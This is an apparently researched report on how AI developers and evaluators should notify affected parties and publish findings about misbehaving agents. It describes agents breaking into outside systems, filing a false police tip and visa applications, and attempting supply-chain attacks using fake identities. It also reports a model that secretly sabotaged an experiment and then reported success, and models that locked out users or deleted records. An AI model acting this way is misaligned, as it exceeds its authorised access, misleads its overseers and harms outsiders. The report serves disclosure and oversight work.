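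The company can also report voluntarily. California accepts confidential reports from the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. By law, the state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The form is also for critical safety incidents, and this leak is not one.

The AI Office has a more suitable channel, where companies that build on another firm's model can complain if they suspect the model's provider of breaching its duties, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The leak alone doesn't prove such a breach. The channel would be useful if, for example, the provider refused to supply information that the Act entitles the company to receive.

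Staff at the developer can use the Office's whistleblower tool to report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety incidents, but only if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported that managers had ignored the mail leak would probably not qualify, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protection.

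## Notifying users and other people affected

People harmed by the behaviour may never see a report sent to a regulator. California keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only yearly totals, from which a customer can't learn that a stranger has her home address. Someone has to contact these people directly and give them information they can act on.

### Deployers, users and outsiders

Deployers can do the most with a warning because they control much of the configuration. A company that learns of the leak in the hypothetical mail assistant can restrict the send tool the same day and search its logs for earlier leaks.

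Users usually can't change the harness, but they can often disconnect an account or withdraw a permission. They can also check what the assistant has already done on their behalf. An employee who reads through her sent mail may notice a wrong attachment that an automatic search for confidential markings would miss.

Some of the people affected never used the model, such as customers listed in a leaked file or the owner of a website that an agent entered. They cannot change the agent and may not know it exists, but only they can delete a false record from their own files or repair their server. They also had no chance to refuse the risk, which is a good reason to contact them at least as quickly as the model's paying customers.

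A notice of a risk warns people that a configuration can misbehave, whether or not it has done so for them, while a notice of an event informs particular people of what has already happened to them. The table gives examples of both.

| Group | Notice of a risk | Notice of an event |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | "Your assistant can send out confidential files. Hold them until you hear from us" | "Your assistant sent these 38 files to outside addresses" |
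| Users | "Disconnect your mail account, or check every attachment" | "The assistant sent this message from your account on Tuesday" |
| Outsiders | Rarely useful, because nobody knows whom an agent will reach next | "Our agent read these files on your server on this date" |

If a company has to warn users about a risk and also tell some people that they have already been affected, it should send separate messages. Someone who reads that an assistant "may" send out files has little reason to suspect that it has already sent hers.

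The developer usually knows its business customers but not their staff or the people whose records they hold. Its notice to these customers should therefore include a paragraph they can forward to users. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, says putting customers' safety first may often mean contacting the people who use the software before telling the public.

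### Warning people before a fix exists

The sender shouldn't wait for a fix before notifying people about an event that has already affected them, because they can limit the damage whether or not the model is fixed. If the notice is about a risk, the sender has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm the warning could do.

In the mail example, the corrected model arrives on 22 February, 55 working days after the developer's planned warning on 7 December, assuming no holidays. At the first company's rate of 38 files in ten working days, another company of the same size and set-up would leak about 209 more files in that time if it wasn't warned. With the early warning, it would instead have to attach files by hand for a few weeks.

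Delaying a warning makes sense when the recipients couldn't act on it, or when nobody has reproduced the finding yet and a second test would take only a day or two. It makes less sense to delay just so the developer can announce the problem and the fix together.

Specifying the configuration in an early warning reduces needless alarm, which is one objection to warning people early. After a vague message, a company that uses the model only for text might abandon it, although the problem has never appeared in that company's configuration. If the notice says "with both a search tool and a send tool", the company can safely ignore it. Recipients that use both tools have good reason to be alarmed, and not warning them would leave their files exposed.

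Notice fatigue is harder to avoid. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG’s annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians’ personal information*, organisations reported 197 breaches in a year and sent more than 3.5 million notices to residents of a state with about 8 million people. Anyone who receives several of these letters may stop reading them and miss an important one.

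The best remedy for ignored notices is to send them to fewer people. Suppose the mail assistant's developer has 2,000 business customers, and 150 of them give the model both tools. A notice to those 150 covers nearly everyone at risk. The other 1,850 receive nothing, so they will be more likely to read the next notice. This works only if the developer knows which customers use which tools, so it should ask them in advance.

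The remaining objection is that a warning can help attackers. This danger is greatest for hijacking, where the developer can leave out the attack text. If an agent has entered an outsider's server, the server's owner needs the technical details because the weakness is in that server. The developer should send the details privately, and nobody else should receive them until the owner has repaired the server.

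### Where the time goes

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. By 30 October 2026 the list contained 59 incidents, and IT Brew reports that the median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. The list can't include incidents that companies never noticed or haven't disclosed, so the true median is probably longer.

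It is more useful to measure the delay in three intervals than as a single total, which doesn't show what caused it. The intervals run from the event to its detection, from detection to notice, and from notice to publication. The last interval can be too short as well as too long, since the affected party may need a few days to fix something before the public hears about it.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
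|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At most about 13 days |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 110 to 140 days passed between the test and publication |
| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Anthropic's visa applications | For 19 of the 20, either 1 to 2 months or 13 to 14 months | Roughly 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |

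In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew that anything had happened.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has an online portal for Medicare statistics. An internal OpenAI agent broke into it on 19 June 2026 Australian time (18 June in the United States) while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of messages that the government gave to parliament.

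OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

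An outside researcher who had noticed a flaw in the portal would have been right to use that address, but OpenAI's own agent had already exploited the flaw and read non-public data. OpenAI wrote as though it were reporting a vulnerability, which made an intrusion look like a routine tip. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said that staff had seen it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A phone call to the agency's security chief, and an email that began "our agent entered your server on 19 June", would have been much harder to overlook.

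Services Australia could also have done better. If staff check an inbox for security tips only once a day, an urgent message can go unread for up to a day.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between detection and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia could inspect the server directly, and it confirmed the weakness within four days of reading the email, including a weekend. Telling the agency in August would probably have been the fastest way to validate the facts.

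Investigating first didn't make the notice reliable either. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Later that month, OpenAI reported in a public statement that the agent had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of that statement. A recipient who is mistakenly told there is no evidence of access may leave a stolen password in use. The sender should list what it has not yet checked, and phone the recipient as soon as it learns that an earlier statement was wrong.

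The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, and the press coverage that Fischer and Presta cite dates from 23 September. OpenAI could have prevented some of the worry by proposing a publication date in its first message.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and used an unacceptable channel. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon conceded both points. He said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, which shows how much outsiders in this position depend on the developer to tell them.

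Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said these changes had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is much faster than 83 days, and faster detection probably accounts for much of the improvement. However, this is a single case, reported by OpenAI.

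In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. It is setting up a task force with independent Australian experts to focus on notification and coordination with the government (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*). OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. At that scale, it needs a standard notice and a list of contacts, because improvising each message would repeat the Medicare mistakes.

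Australian government agencies are also slow to report data breaches. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026) describes a security firm's analysis of how long they take to notify the privacy regulator. These delays don't excuse OpenAI, but they suggest that a deadline for AI developers should come with a better system for receiving their reports.

### Google's Gemini and three companies

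The published dates for Google's case seem to conflict. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* reports that a Gemini model gained unauthorised access to three companies in May 2026, during a test by the evaluation firm Irregular, and that Google confirmed this on 18 September. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

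The test took place in May, between 110 and 140 days before 18 September, so "nearly two months" cannot be the time since the test. The accounts are compatible if Fischer and Presta count from the day Google learned of the break-ins, which would put that day in the second half of July. OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing similar incidents then, and Google may have checked its own tests as a result. This is an inference, and neither account says when Google learned of the break-ins.

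Google says all three companies received a notice, but nobody can judge whether Google acted promptly without the dates of detection and notice. A developer that says it told the affected parties should also say when it told them.

Mondaq also asks who must notify whom when one firm's model escapes from another firm's test. Google trained the model and Irregular ran the evaluation, so each could assume that the other would notify the victims. The contract for a test should say which firm will do this. If it doesn't, whichever firm detects the break-in should send the notice and copy the other.

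### Anthropic's false tip and visa applications

During a test on the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made up and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms.

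A spam filter caught an AI model's false homicide tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic and the police both made the case public on 9 October. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

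That complaint combines two delays, 72 days for detection and another nine for notice. Nine days is much better than OpenAI's 29, but still slow for a false statement in a murder case. Anthropic probably couldn't see from its own records that the filter had caught the tip. So for all it knew in late September, detectives had been following a false lead since July, and a phone call could have stopped them the same day.

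The dates of the visa applications are less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that the model submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article based on foreign press reports, puts one in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026. PJ Media is partisan, but its dates are slightly more credible because it names the department its source works for. If they are right, 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

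Anthropic told officials on 8 October. The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It demanded immediate disclosure, including notice to affected parties, but didn't specify a penalty. Anthropic had described the real-world impact as minimal, which seems fair, since the department processed none of the applications and the tip reached nobody. But those notified can judge the harm better, and a notice that begins by playing it down will probably annoy them.

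Anthropic notified each agency involved but didn't name the outside organisations in its published report, because some had asked it not to, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves. An organisation may want time to fix a weakness before being named publicly. Developers should ask everyone they notify of an event for permission to name them, and leave them free to speak publicly first.

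### What data-breach law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has detailed rules on telling people about a breach of personal data. It defines this as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The breach can be accidental, so a leak by an assistant can qualify even if nobody attacked the assistant.

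Under Article 33, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data must tell the data protection authority about a breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice describes the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, gives the approximate number of people and records affected, and names a contact. The organisation can supply missing details later. A firm that processes data for another organisation must tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay. If the mail assistant's developer processes data for the company and finds the leak in its logs, it has to tell the company.

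Article 34 requires the organisation to write to the people affected without undue delay, in clear and plain language, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The organisation does not have to do this if encryption made the data unreadable or if later measures have removed the high risk. If writing to each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

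The company may therefore have to notify the authority of a breach even when it doesn't have to notify the individuals. In one version of the invented mail case, the assistant sent one outside customer a list of 400 people's names and home addresses. The leak is a nuisance for most of those people, but it could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The company can't tell which of the 400 are in that position, so it should write to all of them.

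Data protection authorities have begun to receive reports of data breaches involving AI agents. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Spain's data protection agency is investigating.

#### When no personal data is exposed

OpenAI's agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names in the Medicare portal, but no individual's records. Rules like the GDPR's would not have required notification. If the portal had contained patients' records, the duty to notify would have fallen first on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach. These rules work best when the organisation that holds the data is also the first to discover the problem.

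Data-breach law fits the Philadelphia case even less well, because the agent gave the police false information without taking anything from them. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data. Most outsiders in such cases therefore cannot rely on data-breach law to be notified. That law also doesn't require anyone to warn deployers about a behaviour that has appeared only in tests.

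If the 72-hour limit had applied to every unauthorised action by an agent, starting when the developer detected it, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. Anthropic would have had to tell the police by 1 October, six days sooner. The total delays would still have been 57 and 75 days, so faster detection would help more than a deadline for notice.

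Such a rule would need a threshold, or website owners would receive a notice every time an agent ignored their terms of use while reading a public page. It could reasonably require notice only when an agent used access the owner hadn't granted, or submitted or changed something without authorisation. The Medicare breach, the false tip and the visa applications would all qualify. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the parliamentary committee that it would welcome this.

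#### The Washington proposal

On 9 November 2026, the attorney general's office in Washington State recommended a narrower change, which would require organisations using AI to tell residents if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation (Riley, 2026).

The proposal would make clear that an agent's access to data can require a notice even if no person ever reads the data. A company might otherwise argue that it didn't have to give notice because nobody had seen the records. But the proposal still covers only personal information, so it wouldn't have helped Services Australia or the Philadelphia police.

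It may also miss the hypothetical mail leak, because the company had authorised the assistant to read the customer list and the mistake was sending it to an outsider. Legislators could close this gap by also covering agents that disclose personal information without authorisation. They should specify whether "using AI" includes a developer whose agent enters somebody else's system during a test, because the 2026 cases show that the developer may be the only one who knows it happened.

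### Two notices for the mail assistant

Both notices below are invented. The developer sends the first on 7 December 2026 to customers that give its model both a search tool and a send tool.

> **Your mail assistant may be sending out confidential files (reference MAIL-1).** Our general model, in the release of 15 September 2026, sometimes sends confidential files to outside addresses during ordinary work, even when its instructions forbid this. One customer found that 38 files had left the company in ten working days, with no sign of an attack. In that customer's tests, the model broke the rule in 9 of 200 tasks when it had both a search tool and a send tool, but in none of 200 tasks with text only and none of 200 with the send tool alone. With the search tool alone, it put confidential material into 3 of 200 draft messages. We don't know how often this happens with other instructions, languages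 or releases, or whether it has happened at your company. Please remove the send tool today, or set your software to hold every message that contains material from a confidential file. Then check the messages your assistant has already sent. If a leaked file contains personal data, you may have only 72 hours to tell your data protection authority. You can forward this to your staff: "Our mail assistant may have attached the wrong files to messages from your account. Please look through your sent mail and report anything you did not mean to send." We plan to release a corrected model on 22 February, but please keep holding these messages after that date. For help, call [name] on [number] at any hour and give the reference above.

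The developer gives the exact release, which companies often omit. Only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's list came with the exact model and version. The developer leaves out the test tasks and the name of the customer that found the leak.

In the version of the case with the customer list, the company wrote to the 400 people on Friday 27 November, two days after it found the leak.

> On 17 November, our AI mail assistant mistakenly sent your name and home address to another of our customers. They were in a list of 400 people, which contained no phone numbers, passwords or payment details. An employee had asked the assistant to send that customer something else, and it could search our files and send mail without anyone checking the attachment. We switched off its ability to send mail on 25 November. The customer says they have deleted the list, but we cannot confirm this, and we don't know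 whether anyone copied it first. You don't need to change any passwords, but please be careful with letters or visitors claiming to come from us. If you keep your address private for your safety, please call us today so that we can tell you who received it and discuss what would help. Our data protection officer, [name], will answer your questions on [number]. We have reported this to the data protection authority, and you can also complain to it.

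The company tells the 400 people that an AI system sent the list, which explains how the mistake happened and lets them ask whether the company still uses it. It also gives the date and exact contents of the leak, so they can tell whether a suspicious letter could be connected to it. It leaves out the version number and failure rate because they couldn't do anything with either.

If the company wrote that "some customer information may have been involved in an incident", a woman who moved house to escape someone wouldn't learn that a stranger has her new address. A lawyer might prefer that wording because it would protect the company a little. The company has to write to all 400 people again if it later finds out that the recipient forwarded the list before deleting it.

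## Publishing the finding

A private notice reaches only the people its sender can identify, so publication is for everyone else, including deployers the developer has never heard of and researchers who want to check the result. These readers need to know whether the finding applies to the configuration they run. Even when a developer explains which configurations it applies to, other people may leave that out when they repeat the finding, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

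### Claude Opus 4's system card

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests, safeguards and known problems. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 could take drastic action nobody had requested. When the model had command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", and found serious wrongdoing by its users in a test scenario, it frequently locked them out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic added that earlier models had also done this, though less readily, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

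Most people heard a version of the finding that left out some of the conditions. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, posted that if Opus 4 thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or lock the person out. He mentioned the tools but not the instructions. A VentureBeat headline about the backlash omitted both, and critics accused Anthropic of building a model that informs on its customers.

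Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour was not a new feature and was not possible in normal usage. He wrote that it appeared in tests when the model had unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

His clarification was accurate for users of the chat website but too reassuring for business customers. A company that uses the model through the API can give it access to a command line and instruct it to "act boldly". Advising users to be careful would have made no sense if the behaviour could occur only in Anthropic's tests.

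A deployer could learn the conditions from the card but could not estimate the risk from the word "frequently". Anthropic could also have put the conditions and the behaviour in one sentence: "If you give Opus 4 a command line and tell it to act boldly, it may contact the police or the press when it finds evidence of serious wrongdoing." People tend to quote single sentences, and anyone who quoted this one in full would have included the conditions.

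### Where to publish

A system card reaches people who are choosing a model, and it is usually published the day the model is released. But a card can run to more than 100 pages, and the developer decides which results to emphasise. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra described outside tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks on open-source software. The launch announcement left those results out, as the security company Socket noted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The announcement instead presented Astra as much better behaved than its predecessor.

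A report separate from the model card can appear at any time and has room for the evidence. It also suits outside evaluators, who don't control the card. However, deployers may never see it. A security advisory is short enough for deployers to read, but it gives researchers little to check. A scientific paper gives the full method, but peer review can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

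If customers are already using the configuration, the evaluator or developer should publish an advisory first and the full report later. The developer should also link to both from the system card, because someone choosing the model six months later will probably look there.

### Stating frequencies after a search for failures

Bowman also co-wrote a more careful publication a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). It reports the results of a deliberate search for serious failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional AI project, with access to the team's messages, files and code. Gemini objected to an experiment, secretly changed it so that it had no effect, and reported that the experiment had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

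After finding this scenario, the researchers ran it unchanged 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models did not interfere secretly in any of their 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 placed holds or changed files without authorisation in 13 runs, but told the team.

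Lynch and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a headline might, for example as "Gemini sabotages its users 55% of the time". Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but they are too few to rank the models. Sabotage in 11 of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74% by Wilson's method, which the researchers used for their intervals. A model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%.

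The search for a failing scenario also affected the rates. The researchers had refined the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have done well only because nobody had looked for a version that would make it fail. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs also included a remark that it might be in a test. The researchers chose a transcript without such a remark as their main example and published all 240 transcripts, so readers can check whether the example is typical.

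One weakness is that GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts into categories and was also one of the 12 models. The published intervals cover only variation between runs, not this judge's mistakes. A second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

The report also includes a case similar to the one in the Opus 4 card. GPT-5.5 ran on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was misleading his investors. In one run, after he told it to stop taking action, it warned the investors not to rely on his figures. In other runs of the same scenario, it helped him or refused to. By publishing these runs together, the researchers made it hard to claim that GPT-5.5 always or never reports fraud.

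An evaluator who has searched for failures should write something like "in a scenario we built while looking for failures, the model did this in 11 of 20 runs with these tools", and add that this figure does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### UK AISI's report of August 2026

UK AISI published its findings on 4 August 2026, a week after it noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

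Readers can easily calculate the wrong rate from these figures. Dividing 19 by 122 mixes actions with runs. Dividing the ten runs that included these actions by all 122 runs gives 8%, but that averages over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate, with 95% interval (Wilson) |
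|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11% to 35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5% to 15%) |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% (0% to 8%) |

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. UK AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. If that agent had never started, the count for Mythos 5 might have been much lower.

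The Axios headline *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) accurately named both companies, but readers could not tell from it that one model took nearly all the actions. The counts for each model belong in the first paragraph of a report, where a journalist in a hurry will find them.

UK AISI openly described how its own set-up contributed to the result, which is the information a deployer needs most. The table lists the test's settings, some of which come from OpenAI's account of the same test, and what a deployer should check for each.

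| Setting | In the test | What a deployer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | The developers' cybersecurity classifiers were off | Whether its own access includes them |
| Internet | Open, so that agents could download tools | Whether its agent can reach addresses it doesn't need |
| Instructions | Named the networks in scope, but not what agents could do online | Whether its instructions cover this |
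| Task | Hard, and in some runs wrongly described so that it seemed impossible within the rules | Whether its agent can stop and report that a task is impossible |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which raised an alert afterwards | Whether anyone would see an action in time to stop it |

Readers drew their own conclusions from these details. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. LBC reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI's dangers, was more troubled by the model's "apparent awareness" that its target was real. UK AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood this.

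The settings are only part of the explanation. They made it possible for the agents to act, as Willison points out, but they don't explain why one model did so in nine runs while five others never did. In some runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside it.

UK AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, and the government did not make its staff available. When the people behind a finding won't answer questions, the published report has to contain every detail readers need.

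### When customers use a different configuration

Developers often respond to such a finding by pointing out that customers get a different configuration. UK AISI had already said that nobody could buy the models in the form it tested. Anthropic's response, as quoted by LBC, thanked the institute and called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic makes the configuration argument about its own incidents, saying that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour.

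The argument is relevant, because a rate measured without safeguards isn't the rate a customer should expect, but the evidence for it is limited. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its cybersecurity classifiers reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. This shows that the product would refuse the exercise, but it is weaker evidence that the product would stop an agent that exceeds its limits during ordinary office work, where nothing in the instructions mentions an attack. The classifiers also flagged more than 40% of the turns when Anthropic showed them only the model's actions, but those were hacking actions.

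Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also built simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance that an agent could not finish without testing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Real tasks of this kind may be rare, and the models may have recognised that the tasks were simulated. Still, the argument about safeguards doesn't show that the finding is irrelevant to a company that gives Mythos 5 ordinary coding tools.

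The most useful reply from a developer would be to run the evaluator's tasks on the released product with its safeguards on, and publish the result next to the original one.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in September

UK AISI's next finding shows how much a result can depend on the test. On 28 September, it reported how often three OpenAI models carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

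OpenAI had published the opposite ranking in its system card, which describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket quotes launch figures showing that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

Both results can be correct, because the tests differed. UK AISI designed its test using information from earlier incidents and ran it on a fully simulated internet, before Astra's release and with the classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed its attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that has just read about several failures may be more willing to try something drastic than one starting fresh.

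The harness's automatic reply was another condition. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the harness told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. The other two models never asked. If the harness had waited for a person to answer, Astra might have made fewer attacks, but Sol's rate would probably have stayed the same. Deployers should therefore check how their own harness responds when an agent asks a question and nobody is there.

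Help Net Security's headline doesn't mention that the attacks took place in simulations, although the article explains this in the second paragraph. UK AISI titled its post "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". Evaluators can't control headlines, but including "in simulations" in the title at least gives journalists accurate wording to copy.

Readers who combine the headline's "despite being told not to" with the 29.2% figure would wrongly think that Astra ignored a clear prohibition in almost a third of runs. The figure seems to come from the original, less explicit instructions. After UK AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra carried out complete attacks "occasionally".

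A published finding also needs to include the number of runs behind each percentage. If UK AISI ran each model 48 times, 29.2% would mean 14 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 43%. With 480 runs, the interval would be 25% to 33%. GPT-5.5's zero would likewise be much more reassuring after 480 runs than after 48.

UK AISI's 1 December report on whether models could break into a well-defended simulated company is a good example of how to publish test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them: safeguards off, no security staff responding, one important Windows protection disabled, and software updates from before September. UK AISI also disclosed that a router error had given the models a better starting position than intended. Without these details, readers might have thought the test was harder than it was.

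UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* instead reported 5 hours 18 minutes and 50 dollars, presumably from the fastest run. An attacker's best attempt matters to a defender, so publishing both sets of figures is reasonable if each is labelled as the median or the fastest run. In the same article, OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

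### Anthropic's evaluation incidents from July to September

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. It tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reported that one had not been reached.

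Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of them led to break-ins. That is about one in 23,500, but it is not the model's failure rate, because a model that never got online could not have attacked anyone. Nobody has published the number of runs in which a model got online.

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which changed several parts of the account.

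| Subject | 30 July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Material searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts |
| Explanation | Closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Damage by Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows | Also deleted records |
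| The research model that stopped by itself | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |

In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model had recognised a real target and stopped, and that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. It warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When it later re-ran the model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. The encouraging example came from a single run, which is not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

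The original explanation had a similar weakness, because Anthropic had taken Claude's written reasoning as evidence of what Claude believed. The July report would have needed no correction on this point if it had described only what Claude wrote. Anthropic says it had limited time for analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Early publication still achieved a lot. The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and they could start repairs within days of Anthropic discovering them. Other developers and evaluators learned that they should check whether their test environments were really sealed. Anthropic also announced that it was discussing an outside review with METR, which later led it to the missed transcripts.

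Most of Anthropic's errors were in interpretation, which the victims didn't need in order to protect themselves. Anthropic could have published the events, the configuration and the safeguards on 30 July, and added only that it was still investigating the cause. Missing an incident was more serious, because the fourth victim learned of the break-in weeks after the others. But Anthropic found that incident only in August, so publishing later wouldn't have helped that victim.

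Leaving out the deleted records is harder to excuse. Anthropic called this incident the one with the most serious impact, and destroying data is much more serious than only reading it. If Anthropic didn't yet know about the deletions in July, it could have said that it had not finished checking for changes to the data.

#### Publishing a search that found nothing more

A company's statement that it found no further cases is only as reliable as its search. Anthropic explained how its second search worked. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful check that it could recognise such cases.

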